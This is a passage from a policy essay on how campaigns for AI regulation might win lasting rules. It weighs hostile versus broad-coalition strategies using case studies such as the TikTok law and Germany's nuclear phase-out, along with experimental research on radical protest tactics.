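The HPV vaccine was introduced faster and more publicly. Its manufacturer, Merck, wanted to establish its product before a competitor's arrived, and obtained an accelerated review. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine for girls and young women only. Merck meanwhile lobbied state legislatures to make it compulsory for schoolgirls. Families thus heard about the vaccine from political news, as a dispute over whether the state should require eleven-year-old girls to be vaccinated against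 a sexually transmitted disease. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a mandate in February 2007, and the state's legislature overturned it within months. Virginia and the District of Columbia adopted requirements, but most states that considered one did not. By 2012 about a third of American girls aged 13 to 17 had received all three doses, while more than 90% of adolescents had completed the hepatitis B series.

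Kahan also had evidence from a 2010 experiment, in which he and his colleagues gave about 1,500 Americans arguments for and against the HPV vaccine. They attributed the arguments to invented experts, whose looks and publications hinted at their cultural values. Participants divided more sharply when each expert took the side people would expect from someone with those values. When the experts swapped sides, the division shrank. So the partisan reaction depended partly on the values people associated with each side's advocates, and a campaign can influence that.

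The comparison has limits. Hepatitis B can pass from mother to child at birth, so officials could recommend vaccinating newborns, and parents didn't need to think about sex. HPV vaccination came at the age when parents think about sex most, and the course cost more than $300. Cable news and the internet had also changed politics between the two decisions. Merck's campaign named no opponent, so it wasn't polarizing in the sense used here. The case is therefore evidence about publicity, speed and the choice of legislatures over health agencies, but only weak evidence about hostility.

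The quiet route did not protect hepatitis B vaccination for good either. In December 2025 a federal advisory committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn get the vaccine. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, had replaced all the committee's members that June. The original policy had lasted 34 years, a good record, but it fell once vaccines in general had become a partisan subject.

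### Who writes the rules when nobody is watching

Some groups also benefit when the public pays little attention to an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributed to voters' lack of interest. Politicians who expect no electoral reward for mastering a technical subject defer to people who already understand it. The managers supplied both the expertise and the members of the working groups that drafted the rules. When the public began to pay attention, politicians had a reason to learn the subject, and the managers' advantage shrank.

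This is the most serious objection to the broad-coalition case, since it suggests that a rule may last only because it demands little. Companies don't spend money to repeal a rule that costs them nothing. A law that required AI developers to publish safety documents they already write would pass easily, win praise from both parties and perhaps stay in force for decades, but it would be a poor fit for the hazard. Culpepper's argument applies especially to frontier AI, because a handful of companies know far more about their models than any legislature does.

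The parties can also stay together without secrecy. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws after weeks of public argument, and the moratorium's advocates had to retreat.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht uses that vote to argue that AI safety groups should not try to organize public opinion. He thinks senators gave way because the opposition looked genuine and included populist Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Had safety funders spent the previous months building a movement on the right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls as bought. Officials care less about the votes of 5,000 activists than about what those activists reveal about everyone else's views, and a crowd that somebody paid to assemble reveals little. Leicht expects that once one group looks manufactured,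 officials will discount spontaneous support for AI regulation as well.

His second worry is that a movement can't change its demands, because people join for a specific one and treat a new one as betrayal. Useful AI policy keeps changing because the technology does. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or on a fixed limit on the computing used in training, would by now be defending something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could tell from road deaths whether they were succeeding, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

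Like Schattschneider, Leicht expects new recruits to change a movement's aims. Without a stable demand or a visible measure of success, a safety movement would drift toward its members' other grievances, and politicians could satisfy it with AI regulation that does not improve safety.

The last danger is that protests could discredit the experts who negotiate with officials. A radical flank can help moderates if the public sees the two as separate. But AI safety is a small field, and the same funders may pay for both the protesters and the policy analysts, so opponents could blame the analysts for the protesters' mistakes. Leicht would rather see narrow organizations, each speaking for a real constituency such as artists, workers or young people. He cites Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children.

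Readers replying to Leicht's essay disputed its ethics and its predictions. John Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk, objected that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who discusses a threat to everyone's children. He added that people believe their neighbors more than experts, and that no mass movement had succeeded without the masses. Leicht answered that he welcomed public engagement and opposed only deliberate efforts to incubate it, which he said would be unnecessary if people cared as much as Sherman thought.

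The distinction between genuine and manufactured support is hard to apply. Almost every lasting movement has had paid organizers and donors, and Olson's account of why people don't take part suggests that those who share a concern seldom organize on their own. Groups like Encode need funders too, so they are open to the charge of manufacturing support.

Another reader questioned the claim about changing demands. The coalition that won Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union reunited within a decade, under the same leader, to complain that elites had thwarted Brexit. In this reader's view, a populist movement can keep enlarging its goals and blame its enemies for each disappointment. The reader thought this strengthened Leicht's conclusion, since such movements seldom produce good policy.

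Leicht does not compare movements that funders built with movements they left alone, so his four dangers remain predictions. His narrow coalitions also have a drawback, similar to the one Culpepper found in quiet politics. Groups that speak for artists will bargain over copyright, and groups that speak for children will bargain over chatbots and images. Each can win a well-supported law on its own subject while the training of the most capable models continues unchanged.

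## The case that interests and institutions decide the outcome

Skeptics expect a rule's survival to depend mainly on who would pay for it, how easily people can replace the technology it restricts, and how many public bodies can block or reverse it. They doubt that campaigners' choices matter much, though organizers who want a villain and advocates of broad coalitions both believe they do. On the skeptics' view, an angry campaign can succeed if the product has a cheap substitute, but even a courteous one will probably fail against a product that millions of people use every day.

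### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave this view its best-known form. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies, partly to test the theory, which he thought misguided, that industries "capture" their regulators. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers, he developed his theory most fully in the last chapter of the resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The theory sorts proposals by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated, so that a few people or firms each have a lot at stake, or diffuse, so that many people each have a little at stake. The four combinations produce different kinds of politics.

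| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: deciding which telephone companies may enter one another's markets | Entrepreneurial politics: safety standards for cars |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: requiring oil refiners to blend corn ethanol into gasoline | Majoritarian politics: adding fluoride to drinking water |

A Stanford teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, also uses telecommunications as its example of interest-group politics, in which organized groups fight each other and most of the public ignores the dispute. In client politics, a small group wins a favor that costs everyone else too little to be worth resisting. For example, corn growers follow the ethanol requirement closely, but few drivers know what it adds to their fuel bills. Nobody has much reason to organize over fluoride, so the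 outcome depends on what voters and politicians come to believe.

Car safety standards face the problem Olson described, since the manufacturers pay and the people who benefit are scattered. Wilson thought such rules pass when a policy entrepreneur, somebody who takes up a neglected issue, uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this to the car makers before Congress passed a safety law in 1966. Wilson's theory therefore implies that hostility toward an industry can help pass a rule, but mainly where a few firms would pay and the public would benefit, as with a limit on training frontier models.

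Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classified policy changes by who gains and who loses from them. Repealing a rule is a separate change from adopting it, and different people may gain or lose from the repeal.

### How a rule acquires defenders

The political scientist Paul Pierson helped to establish the study of policy feedback. A technology rule starts the feedback process by changing what is profitable. Firms then invest in new equipment, close plants or redesign products. They would lose some of that investment if the rule disappeared, and the old product's factories, suppliers and skilled workers are no longer in place. When somebody next proposes repeal, some firms that once opposed the rule defend it, and fewer are left to attack it.

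The regulation of light bulbs in the United States followed most of these steps. A 2007 energy law, which passed the House 314 to 100 and the Senate 86 to 8, set efficiency standards that ordinary incandescent bulbs could not meet. General Electric closed its last major American factory for such bulbs in 2010. When House Republicans tried to repeal the standards in July 2011, the manufacturers' trade association opposed them, and the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Congress then denied the Energy Department money to enforce the standards, but the large manufacturers followed them anyway because they had already paid for the change and customers could buy other kinds of bulbs.

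Feedback can also destroy a rule. Firms that lose money under it but stay in business have both a reason and the means to organize against it. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) analyzes backlash as negative policy feedback, which can arise among elites, organized groups or the general public. According to *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* (2020), whether feedback is positive or negative may depend on the policy's initial support, the partisan setting, the policy's design and how well officials administer it. Lawmakers may have little influence over these factors.

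Attempts at repeal can strengthen a policy too. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, argue that a credible threat can increase support for a policy, even when partisanship is strong, because it draws attention to the policy and triggers loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. But this works best for a policy that provides something people would miss, such as health insurance.

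Polarization makes it harder for a policy to gain defenders. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson have argued that a party's opponents now have strong reasons to keep fighting its laws after they pass. Hacker and Pierson edited a journal issue on how to design policies with feedback in mind, which the publisher, the AAPSS, says policy advisers rarely do. Hacker (2021), in *If Biden wants his progressive policies to be popular and long-lasting*, wants lawmakers to judge a policy by whether it can become entrenched as well as whether it can pass, but concedes that gridlock and polarization make this difficult. Polarization may also prevent laws from getting the routine updates they need, which is a particular danger for AI rules because they date quickly.

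### A ban that both parties voted for

The American law against TikTok, the video app, shows what can happen when the parties agree on a rule but nobody has adjusted to it. Officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, to collect Americans' data or manipulate what they watch. The hostility was toward a foreign rival, as in a statement from the House quoted by The Daily Signal: "Communist China is America's largest geopolitical foe."

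A Republican and a Democrat introduced the TikTok bill on March 5, 2024, and the House passed it eight days later by 352 votes to 65. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, March 13th, 2024* (2024) records 197 Republicans for it and 15 against, and 155 Democrats for it and 50 against. Donald Trump had tried to force a sale by executive order in 2020, but by March 2024 he opposed a ban. Congressional leaders moved a revised version into a larger bill. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 8038* (2024) records that the House passed the larger bill by 360 to 58, and Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, April 23, 2024* (2024) records that the Senate approved it that day by 79 to 18. President Biden signed it the next day. The House vote in March is the better measure of agreement, because the Senate voted on TikTok only in combination with aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan.

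The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that served TikTok could be fined up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline, and TikTok shut off service to American users on the evening of January 18. It was back within a day, after Trump promised to delay enforcement.

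Trump signed the first delay on January 20, his first day in office. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) lists four postponements, to April 5, June 19, September 17 and December 16. The legal publication Lawfare argued that the first was unrelated to the law's limited provision for delay. The attorney general wrote to TikTok's business partners that they were not violating the law. According to Lawfare, companies openly broke a valid statute for more than nine months, relying on the president's assurances.

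On September 25, 2025, Trump declared that a proposed deal met the law's conditions. He also suspended enforcement for another 120 days and told the Justice Department never to penalize anyone for what had happened since January. ByteDance announced the completed deal on January 23, 2026, the day the 120 days ran out. A joint venture with majority American ownership now runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit.

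It is doubtful that the deal satisfies the law, which forbids any continuing cooperation over the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. The venture licenses a copy of that algorithm from ByteDance, which still owns the intellectual property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026). Trump counters in his order that the venture will control the code and retrain the algorithm, with American security partners monitoring it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of Beijing, objected that control of the source code may still let ByteDance manipulate content (FDD, 2026). The deal also looks much like a plan that ByteDance had proposed years earlier, as Gordon (2026) observes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. Senator Ed Markey, who had criticized the law as "rushed and shortsighted"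 but considered the security risk real, complained to the venture in May that it had disclosed little about its safeguards (Markey, 2026).

An older restriction then stopped applying without any vote. In 2022 Congress had banned TikTok from federal government devices if ByteDance, or an entity it owned, developed or provided the app. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of July 16, interprets "owned" as "controlled", so a 19.9% stake does not count. The opinion relies for its facts on a letter from the venture's lawyer. It also acknowledges that the 2022 act, unlike the 2024 one, has no exception for a divestiture, and that this difference, taken alone, could support either interpretation.

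By late 2026, the 2024 law was still on the books, its central ban had gone unenforced for a year, and TikTok had about 82 million daily users in the United States. On the four tests, the law passed with little party division but was not durable in practice. It is hard to judge how well it fits the hazard while the safeguards remain mostly undisclosed.

Interests and institutions explain the suspension of the TikTok law better than the tone of the campaign does. The threat was abstract, while users and the businesses that advertised to them would have felt the loss of the app immediately. The president could suspend the law alone, because the act gives the attorney general sole power to enforce it, whereas repeal would have needed both houses of Congress. App stores had not reorganized their business around TikTok's absence, as bulb makers had around new bulbs. The new venture, an interest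 that the law did create, defends the settlement. It hired a lobbying firm with ties to the Trump administration in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok US Adds New Trio of Trump-Linked Lobbyists From Valcour* (2026).

Advocates of broad coalitions can fairly reply that the consensus was only partial, since the parties agreed but ByteDance went to court and many users never accepted the ban. The case is evidence that votes from both parties don't guarantee a lasting rule, but it is weaker evidence about rules that industry accepts. The law also achieved more than Trump's 2020 executive orders against TikTok, which courts blocked. The statute survived in court, and ByteDance gave up most of its stake.

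### Three checks on rival explanations

Other possible causes are worth checking before crediting or blaming a campaign's tone for the result in any of the historical cases.

Producers and users can both lose by giving up a technology, and how much they lose depends partly on the price and quality of the best substitute. If a rule lasted where a good substitute existed and collapsed where none did, the campaigns' styles may have mattered little. One explanation of why the American parties split over climate change similarly points to the money that fossil fuel companies stood to lose.

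**The number of veto points.** A veto point is a stage at which some body can stop a decision. If a rule needs the approval of four bodies, each with an independent 70% chance of agreeing, it has a 24% chance of passing, against 49% if it needs only two. Repeal has the same odds, so additional veto points make rules both rarer and longer-lived, as in Stephenson's model. Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and traced many of the differences between them to political institutions. The TikTok law shows that the bodies that can stop a repeal may be unable to stop a decision not to enforce, so the veto points on non-enforcement need to be counted separately in each case.

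**Outside shocks.** Accidents, wars, recessions and changes in energy prices can make a technology unattractive or frightening even without a campaign. Comparing places that suffered the same shock with and without a campaign helps to separate the two causes. So does checking dates, because protests cannot have caused companies to stop ordering a technology if the orders stopped before the protests began.

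Organizers can reasonably object to all three checks because campaigners can change the conditions being checked. They can raise a technology's cost by delaying it. A two-year delay to a power station that has already borrowed $4 billion at 8% interest adds about $670 million to the debt. They can also change institutions, for instance by persuading legislators to let states or private citizens sue over violations. If the TikTok law had allowed such suits, a president could not have suspended it so easily. An AI law that only the attorney general could enforce would have the same weakness.

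Even a shock leads to regulation only when someone makes use of it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when news spread in July 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a drug law that October. The scandal explains the timing, but it was about safety, and the law's best-known requirement, that manufacturers prove their drugs work, came from Kefauver's bill.

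The checks can therefore understate campaigners' influence, especially if costs or institutions changed during a campaign. For example, if a reactor became too expensive only after years of lawsuits, the protesters were partly responsible.

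## Does hostile protest win or lose public support?

Organizers who want a public fight expect bystanders to take their side, while advocates of broad coalitions expect many bystanders to be put off. Psychologists have tested these expectations, mostly by describing a protest to some people and a more confrontational version of it to others. Both versions usually have the same opponent, such as the meat or oil industry, so the experiments are good evidence about disruptive and violent tactics but only indirect evidence about hostility toward an opponent, which a campaign can stir up without using those tactics.

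### What extreme tactics cost the people who use them

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The activist's dilemma* (2020) on protests by several movements, including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups. They called a protest extreme if people saw it as highly disruptive, harmful to others or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. The 3,399 participants (PsyPost, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, 2020) learned about a moderate or an extreme protest, then said how much they supported the movement.

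Extreme protests lowered support for the movement in all six experiments. In five of them they also lowered support for its central cause, largely regardless of participants' ideology or earlier views on the issue. The researchers attributed the loss to participants seeing the protesters as less similar to themselves, because they judged the extreme actions immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement.

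Activists often expect extreme tactics to win public support. In an early version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, self-described activists were willing to use such tactics because they expected this. But Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* found that the activists who were surest that extreme tactics raise awareness did not expect them to win converts.

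### Moderates beside radicals

A movement usually contains several groups, so when one loses public support, another may gain it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested for this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group described the same way to everyone. Any difference in how people rated the moderates therefore had to come from what they had read about the first group.

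The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The first group in the story wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured animal blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included throwing stones and bottles at oil company employees' cars.

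Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). A randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect.

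In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group itself fell from 3.94 with moderate tactics to 2.99 with radical ones, a loss four times the moderates' gain. Radical demands reduced its support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and did not reliably raise support for the moderates. An organization with lawful tactics and a far-reaching demand, such as PauseAI, should therefore not count on making other groups look reasonable.

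Simpson and his colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. Next to people who throw stones, a group that lobbies and demonstrates looks less radical, and observers identify with it more. They concede that their design favored this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Nobody tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same, as a movement's opponents often do. Participants' party did not change the effect, but it might have if Republican politicians had been making that argument.

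The moderate animal rights group in these experiments demonstrated outside factory farms and the headquarters of global meat producers, and its rating still averaged about 5 out of 7 in a sample balanced between the parties. This suggests that confronting an industry does not by itself repel people. However, the experiments did not include a version of the group without a target, so they cannot show whether targeting an industry raised or lowered its rating.

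Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, designed a similar test before the American results appeared. Participants read a fictitious newspaper article about two groups, of which neither, one or both were violent. The 485 British participants read about students protesting against a university's cut in sustainable catering. The violent students harassed people eating meat, and their demonstration injured a security guard. The 455 American participants read about a campaign against fracking in Uintah County, in which the violent group rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. The study measured support as willingness to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts.

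In Britain, support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 alongside a violent group and 3.36 alongside another peaceful one, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. In the United States, the gain was only 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. However, support for the violent group there was 0.54 standard deviations lower alongside a peaceful group than alongside another violent one.

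The British sample may explain part of the difference. Fewer than 7% of those participants scored at or below the midpoint on a measure of environmental concern, so nearly everyone already sympathized with the cause. The peaceful group gained support among Americans with high sympathy but not among resistant ones. The American article also said that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, which may have linked them in readers' minds. When Dasch and her colleagues adjusted for each person's rating of the other group, they found gains for moderates and losses for radicals in both countries. That adjustment is hard to interpret, because the article each person read had also changed that rating.

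### Support for the group, the moderates and the policy

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. It compared a control condition with four protest actions: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. People who learned about an extreme action supported the activists less than the control group did. They were also less willing to join the climate movement and less favorable to climate policies, such as making fossil fuel companies pay a carbon tax. These losses were larger for more extreme actions. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

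Chance is unlikely to explain the missing gain. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time. The country, the wording or the order in which people learned about the groups may explain it instead.

| Experiment | Group using extreme tactics | Moderate group | Cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
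| Feinberg and colleagues, six experiments | Lost support | Not tested | Lost support in five of six |
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Lost support | Gained 0.14 SD | No change found |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Lost support | Gained 0.50 SD | Not tested |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Lost support | No significant gain | Not tested |
| Fuller and colleagues, France | Lost support | No gain found | Lost support |

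The last column matters most for legislation, and it is the least settled. Two further studies found no harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes work by Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint alienated people from the activists but not from climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people disliked mass obstruction but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Vigilante intervention against the protesters made no difference.

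However, a finding of no change is weak evidence when the sample is small. A study that splits 500 people into two groups will miss a true loss of 0.1 standard deviations about four times in five. The French experiment was better able to detect small losses, and it found them. Extreme tactics probably reduce support for the policy slightly in the short run, and none of the experiments in the table found that they increased it.

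### Protests that people actually lived through

Outside experiments, people see the same protesters repeatedly, usually in news outlets that have taken a side. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) point out that most negative findings come from experiments with invented groups, while studies of real groups more often find neutral or positive effects. They suggest that annoyance at a first encounter may fade. But surveys taken before and after a real protest also reflect whatever else changed in between, so the field results could be too favorable.

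Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* is a compromise between the two methods. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article they could find on disruptive environmental protests over two years, drew 100 at random, and showed them to British adults. Preliminary results show mixed but mostly positive effects on environmental attitudes. Real news reports may therefore do a cause less damage than the short, vivid stories that psychologists write for experiments.

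Field evidence for a radical flank effect comes from Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. In 2022 its members disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, and *Radical tactics can increase support* reports that increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with increased support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) says this support rose from 50.4% to 53.7% of the population, which it converts into 2.02 million additional supporters. The fund pays for disruptive protest, and its estimate assumes that the protests caused the whole rise, although there was no comparable group that had not been exposed to news of them.

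Backlash can also be brief. Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023, and pollsters surveyed the public just before the protest, just after it and six months later. The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* reports that the immediate damage to public sentiment did not last.

Mayrhofer and colleagues studied a longer conflict in Germany, where Fridays for Future held authorized marches and Last Generation blocked roads. They used a language model to rate attitudes toward Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, and checked samples against human ratings. They analyzed comments from one left-leaning newspaper, *Die Zeit*, and one right-leaning one, *Die Welt*. For every ten articles on Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% in *Die Zeit* and fell by 5% in *Die Welt*.

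The radicals thus helped the moderates among readers who already leaned their way and hurt them among the rest. An average over the whole population could show no effect even as the two sides moved further apart. The short-term gains also did not accumulate. Over the whole period, support in *Die Zeit* comments grew half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for Future. Commenters are unusually engaged readers, so the general public probably divided less sharply.

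Violent protest has a worse record with voters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States during the 1960s. Nonviolent protests, especially when police or white crowds attacked the marchers, drew attention to civil rights and moved nearby white voters toward the Democrats. Violent protests shifted news coverage from civil rights toward what Dasch and colleagues summarize as "social control", and moved white voters toward the Republicans. Wasow used differences in rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King's murder, to separate the effect of violence from other differences between places, because rain kept some crowds off the streets.

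This evidence is valuable because votes are closer to legislation than survey answers are. It is less useful for guiding strategy, because no organization planned most of the violence of April 1968. Other studies that Dasch and colleagues review have mixed results. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and Green parties won fewer votes near acts of environmental sabotage. But during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, conservatives were more supportive of key policy goals where nearby protests had been partly violent and partly peaceful.

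### From attention to law

Campaigners may be tempted to measure success by attention because they can observe it directly. *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organizations and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing party more often than posts about the author's own side, and the hostile posts drew angry reactions. This is the most direct evidence that hostility toward an opposing group, as opposed to disruptive tactics, helps a message spread.

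A widely shared post can still lose public support. Suppose 100,000 people see a hostile post, 2,000 share it, and 3,000 others turn against the cause because of it. The campaign sees the shares but not the people it lost. People who share a post mostly agree with it already. Sharing may still help the campaign recruit them as volunteers and donors, but the number of shares doesn't measure how the post affected undecided people.

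Just Stop Oil attracted a lot of attention but little public support. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could state its demand with reasonable accuracy. In a separate survey, 16% of the public viewed it favorably, with support at 33% among Labour voters and 4% among Conservatives.

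Articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of the protests. In May 2023, more people supported than opposed the campaigners' proposed ban on new licences, but by July opponents were ahead, mainly because Conservative voters had changed sides. Conservative ministers were defending new licences and calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund and colleagues think this campaign, rather than the protests, moved opinion, since few people knew what the protesters wanted. By February 2025, supporters of a ban were ahead again.

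Just Stop Oil still got its ban. Labour, which had already promised to stop new licences, won the 2024 election, and in March 2025 the group announced that it would end its disruptive protests because it had achieved its demand. As Berglund and colleagues say, it is impossible to know whether Labour would have acted differently without the protests. The Conservatives had used the group to justify tougher laws against protest. On the four tests, the government adopted a rule, but the parties took opposite sides, and the rule has not yet had to survive a government that opposes it.

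An unpopular group's demand can therefore become law if a party that might win power already supports it. Time-series research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements, cited by Berglund and colleagues, similarly suggests that protest seldom changes policy without favorable public opinion and political allies. Neither finding shows that a rule won this way will last.

### A study that would settle more

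Most of the experiments measure opinions minutes after people read about a group they have never heard of, whereas real campaigns last for years and face opponents who respond. The field studies cover real conflicts but cannot observe how those conflicts would have gone without the protests. Little of this research examines whether changes in opinion affect what legislatures do, and none of the experiments here compares a campaign that names a villain with one that describes a hazard while keeping the tactics the same.

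Researchers could make that comparison by giving people real campaign material about AI in two versions, one attacking named companies and executives and the other explaining the risk, with the same proposed rule in both. Some participants would also see the companies' reply. The researchers would ask about the rule, the campaign and the other party's voters, and ask again six months later. They would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the versions. To detect whether that difference is 0.1 standard deviations larger in one party than in the other, which is the question that bears on partisan sorting, they would need about 12,500 people, more than took part in any of the experiments above.

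A campaign group could then run the test in politics. It could randomly assign state legislative districts to receive either the hostile version or the other one, by mail and on the doorstep, and compare how their legislators vote. Mail and canvassing would work better than broadcast advertising, which crosses district boundaries. The experiment would measure the effect on votes for a bill, but not on how long the law lasts. To measure durability, the researchers would have to randomize whole states and wait for control of their legislatures to change.

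## Do rules won by conflict last? Nuclear power

The campaigns against nuclear power began more than fifty years ago, so there has been time to see whether their results lasted. Protesters occupied building sites, sued power companies and named the utilities and the officials who licensed reactors as their opponents. Several countries then restricted nuclear power, and most of those restrictions have since been challenged.

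### Germany's phase-out

In February 1975, winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the conservative southwest of West Germany. Police removed them, but within days more than 20,000 people took the site back. The occupation lasted for months, and the utility never built the plant. Protests at Brokdorf and Grohnde in 1976 and 1977 turned violent. In spring 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, about 100,000 people marched in Hanover against a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Gorleben. Lower Saxony's Christian Democratic premier dropped the plan because he thought it politically impossible.

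Both large parties still supported nuclear power at that time. The Greens, which anti-nuclear activists helped to found in 1980, entered the Bundestag (the federal parliament) in 1983. The Social Democrats (SPD), who had promoted reactors while in government, turned against them after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Free Democrats (FDP) did not, so views on nuclear power came to divide along party lines.

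The SPD and the Greens won power in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out with the reactors' operators. They concluded the agreement on June 11, 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026). The resulting law, which took effect in April 2002, banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could generate, based on a life of about 32 years. The SPD and the Greens voted for the law. The CDU/CSU and the FDP voted against it, as did the PDS, a left-wing party that wanted a faster exit.

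Although the industry had signed the agreement, the operators pressed for longer reactor lives, and the CDU/CSU and FDP granted them after winning the 2009 election. On October 28, 2010, the Bundestag voted 309 to 280 to let reactors run for an average of 12 more years. The SPD, the Greens and the Left (the PDS's successor) opposed the extension.

Less than five months later, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had championed the extension, ordered the oldest reactors offline within days. On March 27, 2011, her party lost Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains Wyhl, after governing it for 58 years. A Green became premier. On June 30, the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The CDU/CSU, FDP, SPD and Greens voted for the law. Most of the votes against it came from the Left,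 which wanted a stricter one.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut Germany's gas supplies and reopened the argument. An SPD, Green and FDP government kept the last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months, a delay the Bundestag approved by 375 votes to 216. The CDU/CSU, then in opposition, wanted a longer one. The reactors closed on April 15, 2023.

The CDU/CSU returned to government in 2025, in coalition with the SPD, and has not reopened any of Germany's nuclear plants. The far-right AfD proposed a restart in March 2026, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026). In June, former plant managers told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). But the companies that own the plants have been dismantling them and have shown no interest in running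 them again. The phase-out lasts partly because reversing it would now be slow and expensive. A limit on training AI models would lack this protection, since a company could resume training as soon as the limit ended.

The German record partly supports both camps. The 2002 law passed without the opposition's votes, and the first government that opposed it weakened it. The 2011 law had votes from nearly every party and was carried out with only a short delay. This contrast fits the case for a broad coalition. But the coalition formed after decades of conflict had produced the Greens and made nuclear power an issue that could lose a government a state election. Britain and France kept their reactors after the same accident.

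### Austria, Italy, Sweden and Belgium

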